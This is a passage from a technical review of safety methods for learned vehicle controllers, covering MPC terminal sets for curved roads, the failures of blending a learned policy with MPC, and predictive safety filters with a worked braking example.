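Tearle and colleagues state this limitation themselves: invariance holds on each segment of constant curvature but not strictly across the joins. They report that the controller copes with the joins in practice, and their driving trials support this. The filter also takes the terminal curvature from a point ahead whose distance depends on the requested motor torque, so S_f can change between steps for reasons other than the car's progress. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, the invariance of each separate set is not enough when the terminal set changes over time. Successive sets must also be compatible. For the shifted plan of the previous section, it suffices that the terminal controller leads from every state in the present set into the next one:

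```
f(x, κ_f(x)) ∈ S_f(k+1)     for every x in S_f(k)
```

The filter in the trials did not enforce this. It softened both the track limits and the terminal constraint so that the solver would always return a plan.

The assumption of constant curvature also commonly takes other forms. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) estimates the effect of curvature as a disturbance and recomputes the steady state at every step, but its model holds the disturbance constant within each 0.3 s plan.

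### The road as an opponent

A terminal set can cover changing curvature if it is built for the worst road that could follow. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes computing invariant sets as a game between the controller and a disturbance, in which the largest invariant set contains exactly the states from which the controller can win. In Liniger and van Gool's adversarial road model, the disturbance is the road's curvature κ, which can take any value between −κ_max and κ_max at each step and is known to the controller before it steers. The controller must be able to keep the car in its lane for every possible sequence of curvatures.

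The game uses a kinematic model, which ignores tyre slip. With speed v, wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) and forward acceleration a, it reads

```
de_y/dt = v·sin(e_ψ)
de_ψ/dt = v·tan(δ)/L − κ·v·cos(e_ψ)/(1 − e_y·κ)
dv/dt   = a
```

The combined forward and lateral acceleration may not exceed a_max = 1.6 m/s², a comfort limit that also keeps the car in the range where ignoring slip is reasonable.

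Liniger and van Gool derive one winning set by hand. It contains all states in which the car is inside its lane, points exactly along the road (e_ψ = 0) and satisfies

```
v ≤ √( a_max·(1 − |e_y|·κ_max) / κ_max )
```

From such a state the controller sets a = 0 and tan δ = κL/(1 − e_y·κ). This keeps the heading error at zero and the lateral error and speed constant, so the car follows the bend at its present distance from the centre line, whatever the road's curvature. The speed limit keeps the lateral acceleration from becoming too large. The steering must also be able to turn far enough, which requires κ_max ≤ tan δ_max/(L + e_max·tan δ_max), where δ_max is the largest steering angle and e_max the largest lateral error. The published theorem reverses this inequality, but its proof requires the form given here.

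For a car on the centre line, the speed limit is 40 m/s if the tightest possible bend has a radius of 1,000 m, 12.6 m/s if the radius is 100 m, and 4 m/s if it is 10 m. Using a single maximum curvature κ_max for a whole journey would therefore make the car drive very slowly throughout. The planner instead sets κ_max from the tightest bend between the end of its plan and a point further along the road, 1.5 times the distance the car would need to stop from the plan's end.

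Adapting κ_max makes the method practical, but it also means the terminal set changes over time again. If κ_max rises from 0.01 to 0.02 per metre, the speed limit drops from 12.6 to 8.9 m/s. An earlier plan that ends at 12 m/s then no longer ends in the terminal set, and the car would need almost 2 s of braking to get there. The planner also smooths κ_max over time, so the value it uses can lag behind a bend that has just come into view. The theorem covers only a fixed κ_max, so with the adaptive value, safety depends on the look-ahead being long enough for the car to slow down in time.

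The winning set derived by hand excludes any car with even a slight heading error, although many such cars could recover. To find the largest set, Liniger and van Gool run the removal iteration on a grid of 101 lateral errors, 81 heading errors and 135 speeds, or about 1.1 million points. The computation took between 15 and 136 s for each value of κ_max. The five-state model of Tearle and colleagues would add two states, which at 100 grid values each would multiply the number of points by 10,000.

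An optimiser cannot use a grid directly, so Liniger and van Gool trained a small neural network to tell safe states from unsafe ones. The network classified 99.3% of test states correctly, and false approvals of unsafe states made up 0.05% of the total. But a single false approval can break the feasibility proof, so Liniger and van Gool accept that the formal guarantee is lost.

The size of the safe set also depends on how far ahead the controller can preview the road. For a lane-keeping car, *Safety Control with Preview Automaton* (2019) finds that each additional step of preview enlarges the set, but by less than the step before. With too little preview, there may be no safe set. For the car with the ten-step steering delay, the invariant set is empty if the preview is shorter than eight steps. All these methods assume that the previewed curvature is correct. *Predictive Control for Driving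 under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) drops this assumption and optimises one input sequence that must satisfy the constraints for several possible reconstructions of the road. This protects against the curvatures in the sample, whereas the game covers every curvature within its bounds.

### A strip along the edge of the road

The terminal sets above keep the car in its lane. *A Safe Control Architecture Based on Robust Model Predictive Control* (Nezami, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) instead requires every plan to end near one of the road's edges, so that the car can get past an obstacle standing in the road. Each edge has its own terminal set, a strip 0.5 m wide, and the obstacle's position determines which one the planner uses. In the paper's simulations, the road extends 8 m to each side of its centre and the car is 1.8 m wide, so the car's centre must end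 between 6.6 and 7.1 m from the middle of the road.

The construction uses a linear model with four states at constant speed. It first moves the origin from the centre line to the middle of the strip, which leaves the equations unchanged because a car handles the same wherever it is across the road's width. A fixed linear steering rule then holds the car near the new origin. The model treats the yaw rate needed to follow the road (speed times curvature), wind and modelling errors as unknown disturbances within known bounds. The terminal set is a robust invariant set, one that the car does not leave under any disturbance within those bounds.

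One set per edge therefore works for all permitted curvatures, and the curvature may change at any time. However, the strip leaves only 0.25 m on either side of its middle, and the disturbance grows with speed and curvature, so on a fast or winding road there may be no invariant set that fits. Bujarbaruah and colleagues were unwilling to accept this limitation. Nezami and colleagues widened their target from a line to a strip to make room for the set. The strip must also be free of obstacles, so a car parked at the edge of the road would block it, though an obstacle in the middle would not.

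In 120 simulated scenarios with random obstacles and speeds, the controller always kept finding plans after it took over. An earlier version without allowances for disturbances failed in 31% of the scenarios. But the simulated car followed the same linear model as the planner, with disturbances drawn from the assumed range, so the trials test the method's logic without testing the model's accuracy.

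### How the sets compare

| Terminal set | Model | Computation | Size | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedron of Bujarbaruah and colleagues | 4 states, linear, constant speed | repeated at every time step | limited by one linear steering rule | constant curvature |
| Ellipsoid of Tearle and colleagues | 5 states, nonlinear tyres | one semidefinite program and 1,000 searches, offline | largest ellipsoid that meets the conditions at 21 curvatures | constant curvature on each segment |
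| Formula of Liniger and van Gool | 3 states, no tyre slip | none | only states with zero heading error | any curvature up to κ_max |
| Grid of Liniger and van Gool | 3 states, no tyre slip | 15 to 136 s for each κ_max | close to the largest possible | any curvature up to κ_max |
| Strip of Nezami and colleagues | 4 states, linear, constant speed | one invariant set per road edge | within 0.5 m of lateral position | any curvature within bounds, edge free |

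Neither Tearle and colleagues nor Nezami and colleagues report the volume of their sets, so their sizes cannot be compared exactly. An ellipsoid can leave out much of the available space, especially in higher dimensions. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle fills 79% of it, but the largest ellipsoid inside a five-dimensional box fills only 16%. But an ellipsoid adds only one quadratic constraint to the online problem, whereas a polyhedron can add many linear ones.

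### A larger set or a longer horizon

A longer horizon can make up for a small terminal set because the optimiser extends the set online. Each extra step has the same effect as growing an invariant set by one step, but only for the car's current state.

In the lane-keeping example, the car can reduce its lateral speed by at most 0.2 m/s per step. If every plan must end with zero lateral speed, a one-step plan exists for only 21% of the largest control invariant set, a two-step plan for 42% and a five-step plan for all of it. The terminal set for the rule a = −e − 2w covers 93% with no planned steps. But from the most extreme state, 0.6 m out and moving outward at 1 m/s, both terminal sets require five steps. A larger terminal set therefore helps most when the horizon is short.

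Liniger and van Gool measured the trade-off on a simulated country road. Without their terminal set, the planner needed a horizon of 14 s, long enough to stop from top speed, and took 0.43 s on average to find a plan. With the set derived by hand, a 2 s horizon was enough and finding a plan took 0.04 s, but the car braked earlier for bends and drove somewhat more slowly. With a 2 s horizon and no terminal condition, the planner could not complete the course. If every 2 s plan had to end at a standstill, the car could not have exceeded 3.2 m/s.

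They also compared the hand-derived set with the neural network's much larger one, both at 2 s. The speed profiles were almost identical, probably because 2 s gives a car plenty of time to straighten up and enter the smaller set. The larger set only increased computing time, by about 18% on the country road and 48% in the city.

For a race car, Tearle and colleagues plan 60 steps at 80 Hz, which is 0.75 s. Memory and processing time keep them from planning much further, so they enlarged the terminal set instead. A small set would have made the filter override the driver or the learned policy more often than necessary.

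## Why blending does not prevent failure

Blending is the simplest way to combine a learned policy with MPC, and it applies a weighted average of their commands. It needs no second optimisation, and a single weight, α, on the learned command sets how much the car relies on the network. Tatari tested such a blend on the lane-keeping car in a single-author preprint from August 2026 that reports only simulations. The blend kept nearly all of the learned policy's accuracy but failed in the same three runs.

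### The experiment

Tatari used the same linear model for the simulated car, the training environment and MPC's predictions, and chose MPC's cost weights from 243 combinations. The results for the learned policy and the blend cover all five training seeds. The blend sets its weight through a parameter λ:

```
α = λ / (1 + λ)
```

The blend is pure MPC at λ = 0 and approaches the learned policy as λ grows. Tatari chose λ = 12, which gives α = 12/13, or about 0.92.

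This choice came from a sweep over eight values of λ between 1 and 15, all tested only from the standard start. The score was the sum of the typical lateral error, half the peak error and half the average steering angle. Every blend had the same unavoidable peak error of 0.2375 m, so differences in score depended only on typical error and average steering angle. The score improved up to λ = 15, and the learned policy alone would have scored slightly better. No run in the sweep came close to failing, so the score did not favor giving MPC a larger share.

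Giving MPC a larger share would have reduced accuracy only slightly. With equal weights (λ = 1), the error was 0.0202 m, which retains 70% of the learned policy's improvement over MPC.

Tatari then changed one condition at a time. The table gives the root-mean-square lateral error over 20 s, in metres.

| Test | MPC | Learned policy | Blend, α ≈ 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard start (0.2 m, 0.05 rad) | 0.0283 | 0.0167 | 0.0171 |
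| Start 0.4 m off the path | 0.0502 | 0.0340 | 0.0347 |
| Heading error of 0.10 rad at the start | 0.0402 | 0.0227 | 0.0234 |
| Random noise on the state | 0.0282 | 0.0167 | 0.0171 |
| Tyres 20% less stiff | 0.0300 | 0.0179 | 0.0183 |

The blend stays within about 3% of the learned policy in every row. MPC still has some advantages. It steers about half as much on average in the standard test and brings the error to zero, whereas the learned policy and the blend settle about 4 mm off the path.

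The failures appeared only in the grid of 125 runs, which combines five lateral errors, five heading errors and five seeds. A run diverged if the car got more than 1 m from the path. The blend and the learned policy diverged in the same three runs. MPC never diverged, but it does not depend on the seed, so only 25 of its 125 runs are distinct.

All three failures began with the car 0.4 m off the path and heading 0.10 rad away from it. One policy failed on both sides of the path and another on one side. The policies failed in three of the ten runs with this kind of start, and the overall failure rate was only 2.4% mostly because the grid contains many easier starts. The standard test did not reveal this risk, since the five policies' errors there had a standard deviation of only 0.6 mm.

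These starts lie at the corners of the training range, and the tyres were unchanged from training. Tatari attributes the failures to how rarely training starts fall near these corners. A rough count supports this. With uniformly random starts, 400 to 600 training episodes would include about one within 0.04 m and 0.01 rad of any given corner.

Tatari writes that the blend "attenuates but cannot prevent failure". It attenuates the steering command, but the number of divergent runs did not fall. The published lateral errors for the grid exclude the divergent runs, so they cannot show whether those failures became milder.

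### How little MPC can correct

With α = 12/13, MPC controls one thirteenth of the command. The steering limit is 0.4 rad, so MPC contributes at most 0.031 rad, or 1.8 degrees. Suppose the learned policy steers fully the wrong way and MPC fully the right way:

```
(12/13)·(−0.4) + (1/13)·(+0.4) = −0.34 rad
```

The car still steers 0.34 rad the wrong way. With both commands at their limits, the blend changes sign only if α falls below 0.5. If the MPC correction is only 0.1 rad, α has to be below 0.2.

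The limit on the steering rate weakens MPC further. In Tatari's formulation, MPC's first command may differ by at most 0.15 rad from the last command applied to the car. Once the blend has turned the wheels to −0.37 rad, MPC's next command can be no higher than −0.22 rad, which still steers the wrong way. If the learned command stays at −0.4 rad, the steering angle settles at −0.4 + 0.15/λ, or about −0.39 rad for λ = 12. The angle settles on the correct side only if λ is below 0.375 (α below 0.27).

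The blend always stays within the steering angle limit, which Tatari presents as a guarantee by construction, but this is trivial because any average of two numbers between −0.4 and 0.4 is also in that range. The learned policy on its own satisfies the same limit, even in the runs where it left the path. Blending does not guarantee that the steering rate stays within its limit, because only MPC satisfies that limit. If the wheels are straight and MPC outputs zero while the network outputs 0.4 rad, the blend jumps by 0.37 rad in one step, more than twice what the rate limit allows.

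Some designs add the commands instead of averaging them. *Residual MPC* (2025) includes variants that add a scaled learned torque to the torque that MPC computes for a robot's joints. The sum of two commands can exceed a limit that each command respects, so these designs need a separate check even for actuator limits.

### Why the feasibility proof no longer applies

Tatari's MPC has no lane limit and no terminal set, so it has no guarantee of recursive feasibility, and Tatari does not claim one. But if an MPC did have this guarantee, blending would break it. We derive the argument below from the feasibility proof.

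The proof requires the car to receive the first input of the plan. Under a blend with a linear model, the car instead reaches

```
x_{k+1} = x(1|k) + α·B·(u_L − u_MPC)
```

where x(1|k) is the state that the plan predicted. In Tatari's model, if the two commands differ by 0.1 rad, the extra term at α = 0.92 is 0.46 m/s of lateral velocity and 0.35 rad/s of yaw rate after one step. The rest of the old plan starts from a state in which the car no longer is, so it cannot serve as the new plan.

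Another plan may still exist. Whether it does depends on the safe input set, which contains the inputs at a given state after which a backup plan exists. For a single input, a linear model and convex constraints, this set is an interval. Suppose u_MPC lies a distance d inside the nearer edge of the interval and u_L lies a distance e beyond that edge. The blend moves away from u_MPC by α·(d + e), so it stays in the interval only if

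```
α ≤ d / (d + e)
```

When the braking car is travelling at 15 m/s, 19 m from the obstacle, the safe inputs range from about 4 m/s² of braking to the full 6 m/s². If the learned policy does not brake at all, e = 4. If MPC then brakes fully, d = 2 and α can be at most one third. If MPC instead brakes at 4.5 m/s², which is more comfortable and still safe, d = 0.5 and the largest safe α is 0.11. With α = 0.92, the car would brake at less than 0.5 m/s² even if the MPC input were full braking.

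At 18.75 m only full braking is safe, so d = 0, and any positive weight on a gentler command makes the next problem infeasible. The permissible weight therefore depends on the state and shrinks to zero at the edge of the feasible set, where MPC matters most. Optimisation tends to produce small values of d because the optimal safe input often lies on a constraint. A fixed positive α can be safe in every state only if d has a guaranteed minimum or e a guaranteed maximum.

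One way to avoid this is to recompute the weight at every step. *Efficient and safe learning-based control of piecewise affine systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a safe policy and a set that is invariant under it. At each state, the method finds the largest weight on the learned command for which the blended input is admissible and the next state lies in the set. If the learned command is safe, the weight is 1 and the car follows it exactly. Otherwise, in the interval example, the weight is d/(d+e). A weight of 0, which applies the safe policy alone, always meets both conditions, so the car stays in the set as long as the model is exact.

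The model of He and colleagues is piecewise affine, meaning it uses different linear equations, each with a constant offset, in different regions of the state space. Their invariant set may be a union of polyhedra and ellipsoids, and they compute the weight with a formula instead of an online optimisation. They tested the method only in simulation, on a piecewise affine approximation of a bicycle model. The method is still formally a blend, but its safety comes from checking the next state, which blending with a fixed α does not do.

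### Two safe swerves can average to a collision

A blend of two safe commands can be unsafe because the safe inputs need not form an interval. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, for example, the car can pass on either side, but the inputs between those two options lead into the obstacle.

Suppose the obstacle is 2 m wide and the car 1.8 m wide, so the car's centre must pass at least 1.9 m from the obstacle's centre. The MPC path passes 2.2 m to the left of that centre, and the learned policy's path passes 2.2 m to the right. In a linear model, averaging two input sequences from the same state also averages the paths. With equal weights, the car drives straight into the obstacle. With a weight of α = 12/13 on the learned policy, it passes 1.86 m to the right of the centre, which is 4 cm too close. The car clears the obstacle only if α is below 0.07 or above 0.93.

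This calculation assumes that neither controller changes the side on which it plans to pass the obstacle. MPC replans at every step, so it may switch to the right once the blend has moved the car that way. But blending does not ensure that both controllers choose the same side before it is too late to steer around the obstacle.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, makes the same point about shared control, in which a person and a machine steer together. Linear blending was a standard method for shared control, especially of powered wheelchairs, and *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes it as a common starting point. Trautman points out that no choice of weights works well when the person and the machine choose different safe routes. With similar weights, the wheelchair can steer between the routes and hit an obstacle. A high weight on the machine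 overrides the person's safe choice, and a high weight on the person leaves them with little assistance.

Trautman's alternative keeps several possible routes for both the person and the machine, assigns each a probability, and picks the combination with the highest joint probability. He proves that linear blending is a special case of this method in which the machine's possible routes form a bell-shaped distribution around one best route and the person's input counts as a single exact command. He also states a theorem that blending is suboptimal if either the person or the machine has several distinct good routes. This is slightly too strong, since he notes that blending remains optimal if the two preferred routes lie close together. The paper reports no experiments, so it supports the geometric argument against blending better than it supports his alternative.

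### Averaging two stable controllers

Two controllers that each make the vehicle converge to the path may also fail to do so when averaged. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear systems with at least two states and as many independent inputs as states. For almost any linear controller and any weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second controller that is stable by itself but makes the blend unstable.

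This theorem does not cover a car with four states and one steering input. *On Topological Properties of the Set of Stabilizing Feedback Gains* (Bu, Mesbahi and Mesbahi, 2019) covers single-input systems and shows that the set of stabilising linear feedback rules is in general not convex, so a blend of two stabilising rules can fail to stabilise the system.

An example is easy to construct. For a linear system with three states, three numbers called eigenvalues determine how deviations evolve, and the system is stable if all three are smaller than 1 in magnitude. With one input, they are the roots of a polynomial whose coefficients depend linearly on the feedback rule, so averaging two rules averages the polynomials. Let one controller place all three eigenvalues at 0.9, so that deviations eventually die away smoothly, and another place them at −0.9, so that deviations flip sign at every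 step while dying away:

```
first controller:    (z − 0.9)³ = z³ − 2.7z² + 2.43z − 0.729
second controller:   (z + 0.9)³ = z³ + 2.7z² + 2.43z + 0.729
equal blend:                      z³         + 2.43z
```

The blend has two eigenvalues of magnitude √2.43 ≈ 1.56, so deviations grow by 56% per step. Any weight between 0.2% and 99.8% gives an unstable blend. Giving both controllers a fourth eigenvalue at zero extends the example to a four-state car. No engineer would choose this pair, and a well-trained policy resembles MPC far more closely than these two controllers resemble each other. Still, the example shows that a blend of stable controllers is not always stable.

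To prove stability for a blend, researchers need further assumptions. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, treat the learned command as a disturbance to a model-based controller. Their controller comes from H∞ design, a method that limits the effect of the worst possible disturbance. They use the same kind of mixture as Tatari, but their λ multiplies the model-based command, so a large λ means little learning. With α as the weight on the learned command, their theorem states that the system converges to a ball around the target and stays there. Its radius is

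```
(2·‖P‖·C_D + 2·α·‖P·B‖·C_π) / σ
```

Here C_D bounds the error of the linear model, C_π bounds the difference between the two commands, and σ measures the robustness of the model-based controller. The matrix P defines the Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, and B describes how the input acts on the state. The ball grows with the weight on the learned policy, and even at α = 0 its radius is nonzero because of the model error.

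The theorem assumes that the model-based controller is stabilising throughout the region considered. The argument also wrongly treats the ball as invariant. Cheng and colleagues show that V falls everywhere outside the ball, which only makes the smallest level set of V containing the ball invariant. This level set is an ellipsoid that can extend beyond the ball. An engineer would have to check that it fits inside the lane, because neither the mixture nor the theorem enforces a lane limit.

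Li and colleagues object to assuming a bounded difference between the two controllers. They argue that the controllers may behave entirely differently far from the target, and that there is little point in combining them if they are always similar. The first objection is weaker for steering, since two commands within ±0.4 rad can differ by at most 0.8 rad. But a C_π that large may give a region far wider than a lane.

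Cheng and colleagues used the mixture mainly to make learning more reliable, and it worked well for that. The best results came at λ of about 4 (α of about 0.2) in simulated pole balancing and λ of about 5 (α of about 0.17) in car following based on recorded traffic. Their policies trained with the model-based controller already in the loop, whereas Tatari trained the network alone, added MPC afterwards and gave the network a weight of 0.92.

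### When a small weight is safe

Blending can keep a guarantee if the weight α is small enough and MPC accounts for the error that blending introduces. The applied command is u_MPC plus an error of α·(u_L − u_MPC). If both commands lie within ±u_max, the error is at most 2α·u_max, whatever the network does. With a steering limit of 0.4 rad, this bound is 0.04 rad at α = 0.05 but 0.74 rad at α = 0.92.

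Robust design can cover an error of known size. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, plan with stricter limits than the real ones, so that the car can tolerate any input error up to a chosen bound η. Under their assumptions about the model and the terminal set, the state then stays in the feasible set and satisfies the constraints at all times. Their aim was to replace a slow optimisation with a network that imitates it, and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does the same with a network that provably meets its error bound. But the theorem of Hertneck and colleagues does not depend on where the error comes from, so it also covers a blend with

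```
α ≤ η / (2·u_max)
```

The limits on MPC's own steering also shrink by η, so η must stay below u_max, and the safe α given by this formula is always below 0.5. In practice it would be much smaller. Tatari's sweep starts at α = 0.5, so it does not show how much of the learned policy's accuracy would remain at, say, 0.05.

A blend also limits the learned policy more than the theorem requires. With η = 0.04 rad and α = 0.05, the car adopts only a twentieth of the difference between the two commands, even when they differ by just 0.001 rad. The theorem would still hold if the car followed the learned command exactly whenever it was within 0.04 rad of MPC's, and otherwise moved 0.04 rad from MPC's command towards it. In Tatari's standard test, the average steering angle was about 0.003 rad for the learned policy and 0.0016 rad for MPC, so under this rule the car would probably follow the learned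 command exactly most of the time.

### Changing the weight while driving

Tatari proposes to lower λ whenever the car appears to have left the conditions of its training. The proposal's name refers to vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, in which cars and roadside equipment exchange messages, for example about slippery roads. The schedule would also depend on whether the car's lateral and heading errors exceed their training range and whether its motion differs from the model's prediction. Tatari expects this to turn the three failures into bounded tracking errors, but has not yet tested it. A companion paper is meant to test this and to replace the fixed blend with a constrained optimisation.

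The V2X messages would not have helped in those three runs, because the road and tyres were as in training and there was nothing to report. A check on the lateral error could have helped. At the failing corners, that error grows from 0.4 m to 0.475 m in the first step, which exceeds the training range, and MPC recovered from every start on the grid. But the same check would have triggered in at least 20 of the 125 runs, and 17 of those needed no help. Some of the 17 started 0.4 m off the path with a heading error of 0.05 rad, where the learned policy's error was a third lower than MPC's.

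Changes in grip affect MPC's model as well as the learned policy. On the less stiff tyres, MPC tracked worse than the learned policy, so a schedule that gave MPC more weight in response would have increased the error. Larger losses of grip may favour MPC, but Tatari did not test them, and the linear tyre model could not represent them properly.

The network's weight α must also fall far enough for MPC to outweigh it. Tatari suggests α = 0.5 or α = 0.09 and states that MPC could then contribute up to 0.4 rad. At α = 0.5, however, MPC can contribute only 0.2 rad, which a saturated network command in the opposite direction cancels exactly. At α = 0.09 it can contribute 0.36 rad, enough to outweigh the network once the wheels have had time to turn back under the rate limit.

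Even that can fail if the monitor detects the problem too late. In the simplified lane-keeping model of the previous section, a car drifting outward at 1 m/s must start a full correction by the time it is 0.6 m off the path. It reaches that point 0.6 s after leaving the centre. If the learned policy keeps steering fully outward at a weight of 0.09, the net correction drops from 2 m/s² to 1.64 m/s² and must begin before 0.54 m. The monitor then has just over half a second to notice the problem and lower the weight. If it takes longer, the car crosses the limit even though the detection was correct.

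If the monitor misses the problem, α stays at 0.92 and the car behaves as in the three failed runs. A monitor that catches nine failures in ten would make failures rarer but would not guarantee safety. Tatari would raise λ when the signals indicate normal conditions and lower it when one of them indicates a problem, but this rule does not cover the case where the car receives no messages, so that case needs a separate rule. Treating missing messages as a warning is the cautious choice, but the car would then drive mostly on MPC wherever coverage is poor.

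Tatari also argues that the schedule is stable because λ is a single smooth parameter, but changing the weight smoothly does not guarantee stability. In the example with eigenvalues at 0.9 and −0.9, the blend is unstable for almost all of a smooth transition from one stable controller to the other. Li and colleagues do prove stability for a changing weight, but their weight starts at 1 and never rises. It falls by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its target or the model-based controller has full control. The proof also requires the unmodelled part of the dynamics to be small, and it includes no lane limits on the way to the target. Tatari's schedule would raise the weight again when conditions improve, so the proof does not cover it.

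Even an immediate switch to pure MPC helps only if MPC can still find a feasible plan from the car's current state. To guarantee a safe handover, the monitor would have to check, before the car applies the learned command, whether a backup plan will still exist afterwards. Road reports and training ranges are only indirect evidence that such a plan will exist.

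## The predictive safety filter, step by step

A predictive safety filter uses optimisation at every time step to check whether a backup plan will still exist after the learned command, and otherwise applies the closest input that passes. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, introduced such a filter for linear models. In the nonlinear version, and with an exact model, Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this problem:

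```
minimise over u(0|k), …, u(N−1|k):
    ‖u_L − u(0|k)‖²                       (stay close to the learned command)

subject to
    x(0|k)   = x_k                        (start from the measured state)
    x(i+1|k) = f(x(i|k), u(i|k))          (obey the model)
    x(i|k) within the state limits        (lane, obstacles, speed)
    u(i|k) within the input limits        (steering, brakes)
    x(N|k) ∈ S_f                          (end in the terminal set)

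for i = 0, …, N−1
```

### What each line does

The filter keeps the constraints of the general MPC problem and changes only the cost. The new cost contains no reference path or tracking error, so the filter has no driving task of its own. An engineer who already has an MPC with a terminal set can turn it into a filter by replacing the cost.

The cost is the squared distance between the first planned input and the learned command. If the filter controls both steering and acceleration, the engineer has to scale them against each other. Without scaling, changing the steering by 0.1 rad adds 0.01 to the cost, while changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² adds 1, so the filter would often swerve where braking makes more sense.

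The later inputs do not appear in the objective. Together with the first input, they form the backup plan, which only has to be feasible, so many plans are usually equally good. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds a tiny penalty on the later inputs to help the solver numerically. With this penalty, the filter may alter a safe command very slightly if that makes the later inputs smaller.

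The state limits apply along the whole plan, and the terminal set ensures that they can still be met after the plan ends. Wabersich and Zeilinger also require the plan to stay where the model is known to be accurate, which matters when the model is learned from data.

### Passing or replacing a command

If a feasible plan can begin with the learned command u_L, the minimum cost is zero and the filter returns u_L. The rest of the plan is evidence that the command is safe. If no feasible plan can begin with u_L, the filter returns the nearest input in the safe input set. When that set is an interval, this means clipping u_L to it.

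The filter therefore applies the learned policy's command unchanged when it lies in the safe input set and overrides it otherwise, whereas a blend with a fixed weight gives the policy the same partial influence in both cases. In the earlier example of an obstacle in the middle of the road, a filter would let the car pass on the right under the learned policy's unchanged commands, as long as a backup plan existed at each step.

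The filter also needs no monitor to detect distribution shift, because it passes safe commands and rejects unsafe ones regardless of how closely the conditions resemble the policy's training data.

### Why the guarantee covers any policy

The learned command u_L appears only in the cost, which the feasibility proof does not use. With an exact model and an invariant terminal set, the shifted plan from time k is therefore feasible at time k+1, whatever u_L is at either time. The new command only affects which feasible plan the filter chooses.

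So the policy can be badly trained, random or even hostile, and it can change while the car is driving. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the source of the command could equally be a student driver. They describe the filter as turning a system with constraints into a safe system without them, to which a developer can apply any reinforcement learning algorithm. From the learner's side, the car's dynamics become

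```
x_{k+1} = f(x_k, filter(x_k, u_L))
```

and every value of u_L is allowed, including during training.

In a simulated test of the filter, a policy had to learn to swing a pendulum from hanging to upright (180 degrees) without going past 185 degrees. The policy switched between extreme torques. With the filter, it learned the task after eight attempts without breaking a constraint, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same policy broke the constraints. The test used a version of the filter for uncertain models, whose guarantee holds with a chosen probability.

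The pendulum's terminal set was not invariant. It contained all states in which the pendulum was within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and turning no faster than 30 degrees per second, and its terminal controller applied no torque. A pendulum at 30 degrees that is still swinging outward leaves this set at the next step, although gravity then brings it back. When the terminal set is not invariant, the filter needs a fallback for steps at which the optimisation has no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that an invariant terminal set removes this need in the linear version.

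The guarantee covers only the listed constraints and does not ensure that the car makes progress. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) gives an example from simulated parking. A learned policy proposes a route to each of four parking spaces and assigns each route a weight. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the routes with the highest initial weights. With a filter that followed only the highest-weighted route, the car never collided, but it stopped near the wall and never reached a parking space.

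Jun and Joa's own filter rewards closeness to all four routes at once, so it can move to another route when the preferred one is blocked. With a 2 s horizon, it reached a space in all 50 of these scenarios and in 49 of the 50 without the wall, again with no collisions. The gain came entirely from the cost function, since all the filters used the same constraints.

### Quadratic or nonlinear program

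Schoellig and colleagues state that the filter is a convex QP, and therefore easy to solve, if the model is linear and the state limits, input limits and terminal set are all polyhedra.

The filter's optimization problem is fairly small. Yin and colleagues eliminate the predicted states, which leaves only the N planned inputs as unknowns. For Tatari's car, with a horizon of 15 steps, there are 15 unknowns. The lane and steering limits give 60 inequalities, the steering-rate limit adds 30, and each face of the terminal set adds one more.

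With an ellipsoidal terminal set, the problem is no longer a QP, but it stays convex. The braking car is similar. Its model is linear, but the condition that it can stop in the remaining distance, v² ≤ 2a·d, has a curved boundary. Replacing the curve with straight chords on the safe side would give a QP, but the new terminal set would not be invariant. From a corner where two chords meet, even full braking would take the car along the original curve and out of the new set.

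With a nonlinear model, the filter solves a nonlinear program that is usually not convex. The race car of Tearle and colleagues is an example, because its tyre forces are nonlinear. The problem is also nonconvex whenever the car may pass an obstacle on either side. Solvers for such problems search locally, so they may return a feasible plan that changes the learned command more than necessary, which is inefficient but still safe. They may also fail to find a plan that exists, which leaves the filter with no new plan to apply.

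### The braking car under the filter

The car from the earlier example can brake at up to 6 m/s², and each time step is 0.1 s. The car is 22 m from the obstacle and travelling at 15 m/s. The learned policy has not detected the obstacle and keeps outputting an acceleration of +2 m/s². The terminal set contains all states in which the car can still stop before reaching the obstacle.

The first request would leave the car with 20.49 m in which to stop and a speed of 15.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 15.2²/12 = 19.25 m, which leaves 1.24 m to spare. Full braking from the next step on is therefore a valid backup plan, and the filter passes the command unchanged.

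The second request would bring the car to 18.96 m and 15.4 m/s, where it would need 19.76 m to stop. That is 0.80 m too much, so the filter looks for the largest acceleration u that satisfies

```
(15.2 + 0.1·u)² / 12  ≤  18.97 − 0.005·u
```

The left side is the stopping distance after the step and the right side is the gap. The solution is u ≈ −1.10 m/s². After that step the car has no margin left, so only full braking is safe.

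| Time | Gap | Speed | Requested | Applied | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 22.00 m | 15.00 m/s | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | 1.24 m |
| 0.1 s | 20.49 m | 15.20 m/s | +2 m/s² | −1.10 m/s² | 0 m |
| 0.2 s | 18.98 m | 15.09 m/s | +2 m/s² | −6 m/s² | 0 m |
| 0.3 s | 17.50 m | 14.49 m/s | +2 m/s² | −6 m/s² | 0 m |

The car brakes fully for about 2.5 s and stops just as it touches the obstacle. A practical filter would add a minimum distance to the constraint, but the pattern would be the same.

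### Minimal intervention can be late and hard

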